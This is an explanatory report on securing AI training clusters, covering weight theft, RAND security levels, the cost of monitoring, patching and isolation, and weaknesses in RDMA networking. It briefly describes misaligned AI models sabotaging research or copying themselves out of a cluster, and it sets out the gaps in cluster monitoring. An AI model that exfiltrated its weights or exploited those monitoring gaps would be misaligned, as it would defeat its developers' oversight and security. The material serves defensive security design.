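# Security design of AI training clusters: efficiency, isolation and access control

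## Training clusters, what they hold and who attacks them

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train one AI model. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and fast networks connect them so closely that they behave like a single machine. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

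The security design of a cluster determines who and what can reach each part of it, what can pass between the parts, and what can leave. These choices also affect speed, which matters because a cluster earns back its cost only while its accelerators are busy.

### One training step

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a cluster at Meta that spans several buildings. A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so the GPUs form groups called replicas. Each replica has thousands of GPUs that together hold one complete copy of the model.

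A step begins when each replica loads its own batch of training data from storage. Earlier software has already turned the raw text or images into tokens, the small units that a language model reads. The accelerators run the batch through the model, compare its predictions with the right answers, and work backwards to find the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and amount by which a change would alter the error. In the notation of *SPARe* (2026), a paper on keeping such runs alive through hardware faults, replica *i* computes a partial gradient g_i from its own share of the data. The replicas then exchange and add up their results:

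G = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N

Every replica needs the same total *G* before it can continue. In the simplest form of training, each weight *w* then becomes *w* − η*g*, where η is a small step size and *g* is that weight's entry in *G*. Then the next training step begins.

The exchange runs over several layers of network. Inside a rack, links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators directly. Between racks, the data travels over InfiniBand, a specialised high-speed network, or over a fast form of Ethernet. In Meta's cluster, the delay between GPUs in different racks of the same zone is 7 times as long as within a rack, and the delay between buildings is 30 times as long. Meta's engineers therefore keep each replica inside one building and send only the gradient sums between buildings.

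Both kinds of network between racks usually rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through its operating system. This saves copying and processor time, but the data also bypasses the point where a software firewall would normally inspect it.

Training of this kind is synchronous, so all accelerators must finish a step before any starts the next, and one late gradient leaves tens of thousands of expensive chips idle. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion parameters and a normal step time of about 20 seconds. These figures allow a rough estimate of the bandwidth needed, though they may come from different runs, so the estimate is only illustrative. At two bytes per number, one replica's gradients take up 4 terabytes. A ten-gigabit connection, respectable for an ordinary server, would need about 53 minutes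 to carry them. The cluster has to do it within a 20-second step, for every replica at once. The weights also take up 4 terabytes at two bytes each, so a stolen copy of the whole model would be no larger than the gradients one replica sends in a single step.

Synchrony also makes a run fragile. *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on RDMA faults, points out that one failed GPU, network card or cable stalls the entire job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Engineers therefore save checkpoints. According to *MoFa* (2025), a checkpoint holds the complete training state: the weights, the optimiser's running figures and the seeds of the random number generators. After a failure, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint and loses whatever it computed since. More frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work but put more load on the storage and the network.

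Some teams keep several kinds of checkpoint. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026), which reports on training at an American scientific supercomputer, describes two. Dual checkpoints leave one valid copy if a crash interrupts saving, and long-lived checkpoints of the model alone let engineers go back to a point before training went wrong. Both are sensible, but they put more full copies of the weights on disk, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as one of the ways attackers get in.

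### Four zones and a guarded entrance

A training cluster contains much equipment besides its accelerators. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones. The draft does not cover site perimeters, power, cooling or staffing. The scheme comes from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, and HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023) traces it further back, to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre.

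| Zone | What it does | Main differences from a scientific supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Prepares data, trains models and runs them for users | Many more accelerators per server and rack; less precise but faster arithmetic; networks tuned for constant gradient exchange |
| Data storage | Holds datasets, checkpoints and finished models | Cheap object storage as the backbone, with faster tiers on top; more exchange of data with outside systems |
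| Access | Admits users and administrators; moves data in and out | Also hosts a gateway that takes requests to AI models, often from the public |
| Management | Schedules jobs, configures machines, keeps identities and logs | Much more monitoring, logging and compliance work |

The biggest security difference between traditional supercomputers and AI data centres is in the access zone. A supercomputer admits a known group of researchers, while an AI data centre that also serves its models takes long, free-form requests from strangers. Guo and Tomlinson write that new AI data centres are much larger than the most powerful traditional supercomputers, and that their scale and speed make it very hard to log activity and detect odd behaviour in real time. They also describe a software stack that changes quickly and mixes proprietary and open-source parts.

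AI clusters have inherited some working habits, as well as their architecture, from supercomputing centres, which traditionally control who gets in and trust most of what is inside. The entry controls can be strict. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) reports that users of Isambard-AI, a British AI supercomputer, cannot reach its login machines directly from the internet. They must go through a locked-down gateway and need a signed certificate that expires after a limited time.

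Clusters typically have fewer security checks inside the perimeter than at the entrance. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) describes internal services that any node inside the perimeter can use. Most shared file systems rely on the operating system of the node that mounts them to enforce permissions, so a rogue machine that mounts one "will have complete control of all file system data". Such a machine can also forge traffic on the high-speed network. The nodes that move data in and out often have no conventional firewall, because one would slow them down.

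This reflects priorities rather than carelessness. Scientists share these machines and collaborate on them, and HPCwire reports that availability and speed matter at least as much as security. Those priorities are defensible for open research, but they suit a cluster much less well when one compromised machine may give an attacker access to a company's most valuable asset.

### What is worth stealing or damaging

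Model weights come first on most lists of assets to protect. They are the product of the computing time, data and research that went into a model, and a thief needs little else to use it. RAND names only two other requirements. One is computing power to run the model, whose cost RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that anyone holding stolen weights can remove the safety training. However, RAND also considers weights easier to protect than architecture or data, because they run to terabytes and few uses require reading them in full.

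Most of the defences that suit model weights only partly protect algorithms, because limiting network traffic can't stop a researcher from remembering an idea. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use "insights" to mean new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such progress halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Participants in the study's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen insight is not a working model, and it is worth little to someone without chips, data and engineers. But it may be worth more to a well-equipped rival than any single set of weights, because it improves every later model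 too.

Guo and Tomlinson stress how much training data costs to collect and maintain. But RAND notes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from brokers, so it was never fully under their control. An attacker may well prefer to alter the data rather than steal it, because poisoned data can teach a model bad behaviour. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest of the security levels that RAND defined, counts a model's inputs among the assets to protect. It also includes the model's outputs, because a rival can use them to train an imitation of the model, a process called distillation.

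Poisoning is one way to attack a training run's integrity, meaning its freedom from tampering. Ordinary hardware faults show how hard such damage can be to find. In one of Meta's runs on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silently corrupted data caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and individual investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. A saboteur would presumably introduce less obvious errors. Thiergart argues that covert sabotage with gradual effects could set a developer back substantially, perhaps permanently if it happened when AI was starting to automate AI research.

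The last asset is availability, meaning that the run keeps going. Synchronous training lets an attacker do a lot of damage with few faults. Salpekar and colleagues report that a fully synchronous run at about 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes to recover from a failure, so someone able to cause one fault every 10 minutes could halt it more or less completely. Natural failures already occur every 18 minutes, so the first few attacks would look like ordinary faults. Meta's newer method lets healthy replicas continue while a failed one restarts, which saves time and also makes this attack less effective.

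### How strong the attackers are

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, give the field a common scale. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. The figures below, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce from the 2024 report, are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
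| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

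Insiders fit awkwardly in the SL3 row. A disgruntled employee has nowhere near a million dollars or ten colleagues, but starts with access that the other attackers in that row have to gain. RAND grouped them together because a robust defence against either costs about the same.

The operations in the top two rows also differ in frequency. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets. Thiergart and colleagues use the SL5 figures as their threat model, and their main case is an AI company close to fully automating AI research.

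RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level describes. For SL5, it says only that one could plausibly make that claim, and in 2024 it judged the level out of reach. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore more reliable as descriptions of attackers than as guarantees about defences. In May 2025, Thiergart informally guessed that most leading developers had just about completed SL2 and were moving into SL3.

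The budgets attackers need may also be falling. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to empower attackers with fewer resources, and Guo and Tomlinson say that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster to develop. If so, work that took ten professionals in 2024 will take fewer, and a defence built for the SL3 row will face attackers the table places lower down.

### Where the attackers stand

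Strength is only half of a threat model. The other half is position, and for the design of a cluster it may matter more.

Outsiders have to get in through the access zone, an employee's device or the building. RAND catalogued 38 ways to do so, in nine categories. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights.

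Insiders already have access. The experts in RAND's study disagreed about a great deal, but they generally agreed that employees, contractors and administrators are a significant risk. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Defences against insiders also help against outsiders with stolen credentials, because the system treats them as employees.

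Suppliers can reach a cluster through the software and hardware its owner installs. In December 2022 attackers planted a malicious package, torchtriton, among the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply-chain attacks as feasible for attackers at every level of the scale, including amateurs. Tampering with hardware is much harder, since it requires something such as physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer. It can also last longer, because compromised firmware (the low-level software built into a device) can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

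Co-tenants are the other customers or teams on the same machines. If the operator does not clear an accelerator's memory properly between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read what the last one left behind. Users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights protected from the operator, and the operator has to guard against hostile code from either of them.

The newest source of threat is the AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools. Guo and Tomlinson class agents as insiders because of their autonomy. Thiergart and colleagues likewise treat models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the cluster as a distinct form of insider threat. They believe that defences against states also protect against much of this threat, but that belief has been tested little, and the first version of their standard contains no measures aimed specifically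 at misaligned models. An agent has access without stealing it, because its operators give it permissions, and often a place to run code, so that it can do useful work.

### Efficiency against security

Many features that make a cluster fast also help one of these attackers. The gradient network routinely moves as much data as the whole model contains. RDMA is fast because it bypasses the operating system, where many checks would otherwise run. A shared file system lets a job restart quickly on fresh machines, but it also exposes the job's checkpoints to any node that can mount it. Sharing accelerators keeps the chips busy, but it also runs unrelated users' jobs on the same hardware.

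RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would reverse such choices. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Some thought a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights would be extremely useful and barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and crippling. Part of the disagreement is about facts that engineers can measure, but even perfect measurements would not remove the underlying conflict, because the shared, fast, lightly checked paths that make training efficient are harder to secure than separate, slow, checked ones.

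## What security costs a training run in time and idle hardware

Security measures can burden a training run in four ways. They can lengthen each step, for example when a monitoring program interrupts a server's work. They can leave accelerators idle when engineers have to restart machines for a software update or when a job can't use accelerators on both sides of a security boundary. They can slow researchers, because someone who waits a day for permission to read a dataset runs fewer experiments, even if no accelerator stops. They also take money and construction time. *HPC STX Outbrief* (Lee, 2025), a summary of a meeting of about 60 people who work on the security of government supercomputers, reports waits of up to 60 months for electrical equipment. An operator that decides late to build a separate hall for sensitive work may therefore wait years for it.

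A single overhead percentage can't describe the effect of a security measure, because a measure can do little harm by one of these counts and a lot by another. Encryption inside the accelerators mainly lengthens training steps, while access rules mainly slow researchers. A separate cluster for secret work doesn't lengthen steps, but half of it may sit idle.

### How a short pause spreads

In synchronous training, a pause on one node (a server, usually with eight accelerators) holds up all the others. Suppose that in each step every one of *N* nodes pauses for a time *d* with probability *p*. The chance that a given node does not pause is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The job loses *d* whenever at least one node pauses, so on average:

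delay per step = *d* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)

Take a security program that pauses its node for 50 milliseconds in one step out of 1,000.

| Nodes in the job | Steps with at least one pause | Average delay per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 ms |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.8 ms |
| 2,000 | 86% | 43 ms |
| 10,000 | almost all | 50 ms |

If all 2,000 nodes instead pause at the same moment, once every 1,000 steps, the average delay falls back to 0.05 milliseconds per step. The nodes do as much security work as before, but the job loses less than one eight-hundredth as much time. The 43-millisecond delay when nodes pause at different times is 0.2% of the 20-second step that Salpekar and colleagues mention, and over 4% of a one-second step.

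The formula assumes that the pauses are independent and equally long, that every pause stops the accelerators on its node, and that the nodes wait for each other once per step. The last assumption makes the result too low for many jobs, because groups of accelerators also exchange partial results in every layer of the model. Pauses that fall between different exchanges add up instead of overlapping. In the extreme case, each pause delays the whole job by its full length, and the average loss is *N* × *p* × *d*, or 100 milliseconds in the example.

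Not every CPU pause stops the GPUs, because the CPU normally queues their work well in advance. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, trained a small model on four GPUs and deliberately delayed the CPU by up to 20 milliseconds. Only delays of milliseconds affected the GPUs. A security program that interrupts the CPU for a few microseconds should therefore barely slow training, however many nodes run it, but a 50-millisecond pause is long enough to have a noticeable effect.

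### Slow nodes in real training runs

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had almost exactly the problem in the example, though security wasn't the cause. Python, the language that controls most training jobs, occasionally pauses a program to reclaim unused memory. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these pauses can last hundreds of milliseconds and that workers pause at different times, so every pause stalls the whole job. ByteDance's engineers turned off the automatic mechanism and made all workers pause together every 500 steps. This gave a 12.6% improvement on one job with 128 groups of workers training in parallel.

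Even so, most jobs at ByteDance do not use the fix. The right interval differs from job to job, and if it is too long, the job runs out of memory and crashes. Synchronised security scans would be easier to schedule, since a late scan doesn't crash anything, but an intruder who learns the schedule knows when to avoid suspicious activity.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much time jobs lose to slow workers of every kind. They took timing records from 3,079 jobs, each on at least 128 GPUs, and replayed each job in a simulator with the slow operations set to a typical duration. 42.5% of the jobs had run at least 10% slower than in the simulation, and slow workers wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. The main causes were the memory pauses and an uneven division of the model or the data between workers.

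They found that larger jobs were not clearly slower, which seems to contradict the formula. They suggest that this is because ByteDance's staff watch the largest jobs most closely, and because jobs with very long inputs, which are slowed most, tend to use fewer GPUs. The formula describes how one kind of delay grows when nothing else changes, so it can't be used to predict that a large job will be slower than a small one.

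Nodes finish at different times even when nothing is wrong. Devraj and colleagues recorded about 300,000 exchanges between GPUs of the same type doing identical work, and found that the GPUs arrived hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. Most of the difference came from small variations in how long the same matrix multiplication took. In their model, the wait for the slowest GPU grows at least with the logarithm of the number of GPUs, so each doubling of the GPU count adds at least a fixed amount to the wait. A security pause delays the job only if it makes a node finish later than the one that would have finished last anyway, so pauses of a few microseconds will mostly be absorbed by the existing differences.

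Researchers disagree about how often faulty machines slow training jobs. Lin and colleagues report that problem machines caused most of the slowdown in only 1.7% of slow jobs, although those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which slow hardware affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 35% on average. According to Lin and colleagues, that study had only 27 jobs of this size and came from a shared cluster, where jobs compete for resources. Liu, Patni and colleagues at Amazon report in *Guard* (2026) that finding slow nodes and keeping them out cut the average step from 17 seconds to 10 on a run across thousands of GPUs.

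Amazon also reports that wrong CPU settings, such as too few cores for each job, reduced training speed by up to 15% with the same GPUs. The CPUs load data, save checkpoints and coordinate the GPUs, and a security program on the node competes with those tasks for CPU time.

*The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance* (Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin, 2003) investigated why a physics program took twice as long as predicted on 4,096 processors of ASCI Q, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer. The operating system's background activity took at most 2.5% of any processor's time, but the program synchronised so often that some processor was nearly always late, and the others had to wait for it. On more than 256 nodes, the program ran faster on three of each node's four processors than on all four, because the fourth could handle the background work. Reducing interference from the background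 work made applications run up to twice as fast.

Setting one processor aside for system work took a quarter of a node's processing capacity when a node had four. ByteDance's servers have a few hundred processor cores each, so an operator can reserve a few for security software with little loss of capacity, provided the training job still has enough. Operators still need to measure whether a particular program slows a particular job. Hoefler, Schneider and Lumsdaine (2010), in *Characterizing the Influence of System Noise on Large-Scale Applications by Simulation*, warned that artificial models of such interference give only limited insight into how real applications behave.

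### Four ways to monitor a cluster

An operator can look for intruders on the node itself, on a separate processor on its network card, on the switches, or in a copy of the traffic on a cable.

A security agent is a program that runs on a node and reports what other programs on that node do. On Linux, many agents use eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares several ways of recording kernel activity and rates eBPF as the only one that fully meets its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety.

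*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) reports how much time one such monitor adds to opening and closing a file, which took 1,318 nanoseconds without it. The monitor added 61 nanoseconds (4.6%) for programs outside its rules and up to 432 nanoseconds (32.8%) for a rule with ten conditions. Even at the higher figure, a training process that opened 1,000 files during a 20-second step would lose less than half a millisecond, and work already queued for the GPU would probably absorb the delay. Heavier tasks, such as a scan of the whole disk, are more likely to delay the accelerators.

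Agents also miss some activity. *gpu_ext* (2025) notes that eBPF programs on the host can't observe critical events on the GPU, and *eACGM* (2025) notes that general-purpose tools don't record communication between the nodes of a training job. RDMA transfers bypass the operating system, so agents largely miss them too. An intruder who controls the kernel can switch the agent off or feed it false information.

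Some network cards have their own processor and operating system. A security sensor running there takes no time from the node's main processor and can keep working after an intruder has taken over the node. The traffic it can monitor depends on which card it runs on. ByteDance's servers have four or eight cards for training traffic and a separate one for storage and management. A sensor on the storage and management card could catch unusual reads of checkpoints but would miss the entire gradient exchange.

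Switches already count the data that passes through them, which provides a record of which machines communicate and how much, with little overhead. A passive tap copies all the traffic on a link for other equipment to inspect. NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) suggests inspecting a copy wherever a firewall would slow down large data flows. Avoiding this slowdown matters most on the gradient network, because the slowest flow determines when a whole exchange finishes (*NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, 2026). However, inspecting a copy can raise an alarm only after the data has passed.

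A tap on the gradient network would also have to inspect 200 gigabytes per second for each replica, based on the earlier estimate of 4 terabytes of gradients per replica in a 20-second step. Guo and colleagues warn that large, fast flows can overwhelm standard monitoring tools. Taps make more sense on the links into and out of the cluster, which carry less data and which a thief has to use.

| Method | What it records | What it misses | Known cost |
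|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the node | Programs, files, ordinary network connections | Work inside the GPU, most RDMA traffic, anything an intruder in the kernel hides | 61 to 432 nanoseconds per file opened and closed, in one test |
| Sensor on a network processor | Traffic through its own card | Activity inside the node, traffic on other cards, encrypted contents | No processor time on the node; effect on training speed unclear |
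| Switch telemetry | Which machines communicate, when and how much | Contents, and traffic that never leaves the node | Collection and storage; effect on training speed unclear |
| Passive tap | Everything on one link | Other links, encrypted contents | Capture equipment; no inspection delay on the original traffic |

The overhead measurements cover only agents, mostly on single machines. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) describes a trade-off between processor time and speed of detection on one node, and leaves tests across many nodes to future work. The other three methods should disturb training less because they run elsewhere, but that is a judgement based on their design, not a measurement. A sensor that shares a card with training traffic could still delay that traffic.

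Checking less often saves processor time but gives an intruder longer to act. Amazon's system collects temperatures, clock speeds, power use and network errors every 30 to 60 seconds, which is often enough to find a failing fan. But in 60 seconds, a single 400-gigabit network card can transfer 3 terabytes, three quarters of the 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier estimate.

False alarms can waste more machine time than the monitoring itself uses. In Amazon's tests, the system wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy samples. To limit the disruption, it matches its response to the slowdown. A suspect node that isn't delaying the job keeps running under closer watch. If the slowdown is about 10%, the system waits until the next checkpoint to replace the node, and if it is 20% or more, the system restarts the job immediately with a replacement. A security team can't copy this scheme directly,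 because a node under an attacker's control may run at full speed. The team has to decide how much evidence justifies stopping thousands of accelerators, and a detector with Amazon's false-alarm rate would be far too unreliable to make that decision alone.

### Patching a run that lasts for months

Engineers usually have to restart a node to update its kernel, and a fully synchronous job can't continue while nodes are missing. A restart that idles 20,000 accelerators for half an hour wastes 10,000 accelerator-hours. Weekly restarts of that length would take up 0.3% of the run, which most developers could probably accept, while daily restarts would take up 2%.

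The pressure to patch often is growing because the number of newly recorded software flaws keeps rising and AI tools now help find them. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, and any one cluster runs only a small part of the affected software, so operators can prioritize patches. A flaw in the kernel that every node runs may justify stopping the training job, while a flaw in an unused package can wait.

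Rolling patches avoid stopping the whole cluster by updating a few nodes at a time. The Ohio Supercomputer Center, a university facility, used this method in June 2026 to fix a flaw in the Linux kernel. Staff restarted the login nodes first and then the compute nodes in turn, without affecting running jobs (*Rolling Reboot for Security Fix*, 2026). They began on 11 June, had 29 compute nodes left on 17 June and reported completion on 22 June, so some nodes kept the flaw for at least six days after the work began.

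That approach suits a centre where jobs end and free their nodes. A training job can occupy the same nodes for three months, and Guo and colleagues note that long jobs can outlast an organisation's deadline for installing patches. But training jobs stop anyway when hardware fails. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Meta's figure of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 20,000 accelerators would stop about every two and a half hours.

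Operators can use each of these stops to swap in patched machines. With eight accelerators per node, the job has 2,500 nodes. If the operator keeps 50 patched spares, engineers can exchange 50 nodes at every stop, then patch the ones they removed for use at the next. After 50 rounds, or a little over five days, every node has the patch, without any extra stops. This requires 2% more hardware, though operators keep some spares for failures anyway. The schedule is tight because Amazon's performance test for a node returning to service takes one to two hours. Old and new software also have to work together in the same job for five days. Meta's newer training method, in which healthy replicas continue while another restarts, could let engineers patch a whole replica at a time.

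Five days is too long if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. In that case engineers can save a checkpoint, stop the job, patch every node at once and restart. The job loses hardly any finished work, but all its accelerators are idle until it restarts. Stopping without saving a new checkpoint is faster still, but loses everything the job has computed since the last one.

Patches also carry risks. Guo and colleagues point out that a test system as large as the real one is often impractical, so a patch may first be tested at full scale during the training run itself. A rolling patch is preferable when time allows because it exposes only a few nodes to a bad update at first. Administrators can conveniently run rolling upgrades as scheduled jobs with full privileges, but whoever controls the scheduler can then run privileged code on every node.

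### Accelerators on the wrong side of a boundary

Dividing a cluster for security can leave accelerators idle for as long as the division remains, whereas patching idles them only temporarily. Suppose an operator splits 10,000 accelerators into two equal pools, one for secret projects and one for everything else. Neither pool can run a job that needs 6,000 accelerators, even if all 10,000 are free. The undivided cluster could run that job and have 4,000 accelerators left for other work.

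Dividing the cluster can also delay smaller jobs. If each pool runs a job on 4,000 accelerators and has 1,000 left over, another job that needs 2,000 has to wait while a fifth of the hardware sits idle. The undivided cluster would have had room for it. Training steps are no slower, so a benchmark of training speed would not show the delay or the idle hardware.

The operator can reduce this waste by moving machines from one pool to the other between jobs, as long as it clears them first. It can also fill the gaps with small jobs, which suits a company that runs many experiments better than one that puts most of its hardware into a single large run. Letting one job span both pools would eliminate the waste, but it would also open a path between them. Financial pressure to share is strong. Lee reports that the rising cost of systems has made government sites more interested in putting several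 tenants on the same machine.

### How NIST adjusts its controls for supercomputers

Guo and colleagues' guidance, SP 800-234, is an overlay, a set of adjustments that fit a general list of security controls to one kind of system. The list contains 287 controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. The overlay adds a control limiting how many sessions a user can have open at once, and attaches guidance or comments to 60 of the resulting 288. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May, also with 60 adjusted controls. The table gives examples of adjustments from the 2025 draft and the weakness each one leaves.

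| Usual control | Adjustment for supercomputers | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log security events | Remove duplicates; log the management zone in most detail and the computing zone in least | The computing zone holds the weights during training |
| Scan machines for flaws | Scan one of several identical nodes, or one copy of a shared system image | A node that an attacker has altered is no longer identical |
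| Inspect traffic on its way through | Inspect a copy and let the original pass | The alarm may come too late |
| Encrypt data in transit | Encrypt external links; a private network may replace encryption inside | Someone with access to the private network can read the data |
| Scan files for malicious code | Watch running processes; avoid regular scans of very large file systems | Dormant files may go unnoticed |
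| Log out inactive users | Keep sessions open while their jobs run | An intruder may take over an open session |

Most of these adjustments make sense for a research centre with moderate risks. Logs from thousands of nodes often record the same event many times, and a forced logout can leave a long job hanging. But Guo and colleagues warn that cutting logs of privileged actions may be riskier than cutting other logs, and they require operators to clear an accelerator's data before the next user gets access to it.

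Guo and Tomlinson intend to base NIST's guidelines for AI data centres partly on this overlay, but a cluster that trains a frontier model has more at stake than a research centre. The low priority for logs from the computing zone seems the least suitable part to carry over, since an attacker after the weights would target that zone. A dedicated training cluster can, however, use some controls that a research centre can't. Guo and colleagues call a list of approved programs impractical where many users bring and compile their own software. A long training run uses much the same programs throughout, so its operator could keep such a list and check each program once, when it starts, without adding time to the training steps that follow.

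## Isolation between jobs, teams and customers

Isolation prevents one job, user or machine from reading or altering another's data or slowing its work. An operator can draw the boundary at several layers, from a container on a shared server to a separate cluster. The most important choice is which component enforces the boundary, because a flaw in that component lets an attacker through even if everything else works.

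### Five places to draw the boundary

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the server. All containers on a server share one operating-system kernel. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and an underlying layer of software, called a hypervisor, divides the hardware among them. A bare-metal tenant rents a whole server instead of sharing one with other tenants.

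A network partition divides machines into groups that can't exchange traffic, even though they use the same switches and cables. It complements the first three layers because a tenant with its own server still shares a network with other tenants. Physically separate clusters share no machines, switches or storage.

| Layer | What tenants have to trust | What a flaw exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
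| Container | The shared kernel and the privileged software that starts containers | Every container on the server | Almost no loss of speed; small jobs pack tightly |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware that confines each device | Every virtual machine on the server | Usually small if the job has direct access to its accelerators |
| Whole server | Firmware, the management controller and the cleaning between tenants | The next tenant, or other servers through the management network | No loss of speed; unused accelerators sit idle |
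| Network partition | Network cards, switches and the software that configures them | Traffic and memory in other partitions | Little loss of speed; partitions can still congest shared links |
| Separate cluster | Staff, suppliers and whatever carries data in and out | Whatever that person, part or link can reach | Duplicate equipment and idle capacity |

Reserving whole servers wastes the most capacity when jobs are small. A customer who needs two accelerators on an eight-accelerator server leaves six idle, whereas a frontier training run fills its servers anyway. Operators who want high utilisation instead let several tenants take turns on one accelerator, so the chip and its driver must keep the tenants separate.

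### Why RDMA is a special case

The operating system helps to set up an RDMA connection, but the transfers bypass it and its firewall. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, describes the checks that the receiving network card makes instead. A server registers a region of its memory and gets a key for it. A remote machine can read or write that region if its request has the right key, names an existing connection and asks for an address inside the region. The card drops all other requests without notifying the application. The server's processor doesn't handle accepted or dropped requests, so the server's logs record neither.

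Anyone with a valid key and address can therefore use the memory (*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload*, 2025). *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) warned that these keys were not really secret. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) then demonstrated working attacks that injected packets into other users' connections, accessed memory without permission and blocked service. In a talk on the work, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight proposed mitigations. The underlying weakness is that network cards generated keys and connection numbers in predictable patterns and sent them unencrypted. This was tolerable in the scientific clusters where RDMA began, because their operators trusted every machine.

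Software often weakens isolation further by leaving RDMA's own protections unused. Xing and colleagues examined 13 publicly available RDMA systems and found that none used memory windows, a feature that can restrict a piece of memory to a single connection.

Storage is especially sensitive in a training cluster because it holds the checkpoints. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that an unprivileged user could inject packets into any RDMA connection on the same server's network card and use this to access blocks on remote drives without permission. The attacks worked against the two most popular implementations of a common protocol for networked storage.

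Xing and colleagues' defence puts the checks into programmable switches. A switch can identify where a packet entered the network, so it can drop packets with forged senders. It can also enforce access lists and record which memory each machine reads. The switches do this at hardware speed, and RDMA transfers kept their normal performance in tests. However, the design relies on the network itself being trustworthy, and it covers RDMA over Ethernet, not InfiniBand.

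On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager configures the network and gives each port one or more partition keys. Network cards reject packets from other partitions, and operators can configure switches to do the same. Security guidelines from Nvidia (2025), which makes most InfiniBand equipment, treat the subnet manager, its authentication keys and the partitions as the main components to protect. Anyone who controls the subnet manager can change the partitions, so it needs at least as much protection as the machines it separates.

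All these components have had flaws of their own:

- In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed an authentication flaw in Unified Fabric Manager, its software for managing InfiniBand networks. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026), a notice from Croatia's computer emergency team, gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and says that it could allow an attacker to run code.
- The same month, Nvidia fixed two high-severity flaws in Cumulus Linux, an operating system for Ethernet switches, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026).
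- Dell's *DSA-2026-119* lists fixes for Nvidia's ConnectX and BlueField network cards.

Patches exist for these flaws, but an operator has to install them on equipment that carries the gradient exchange.

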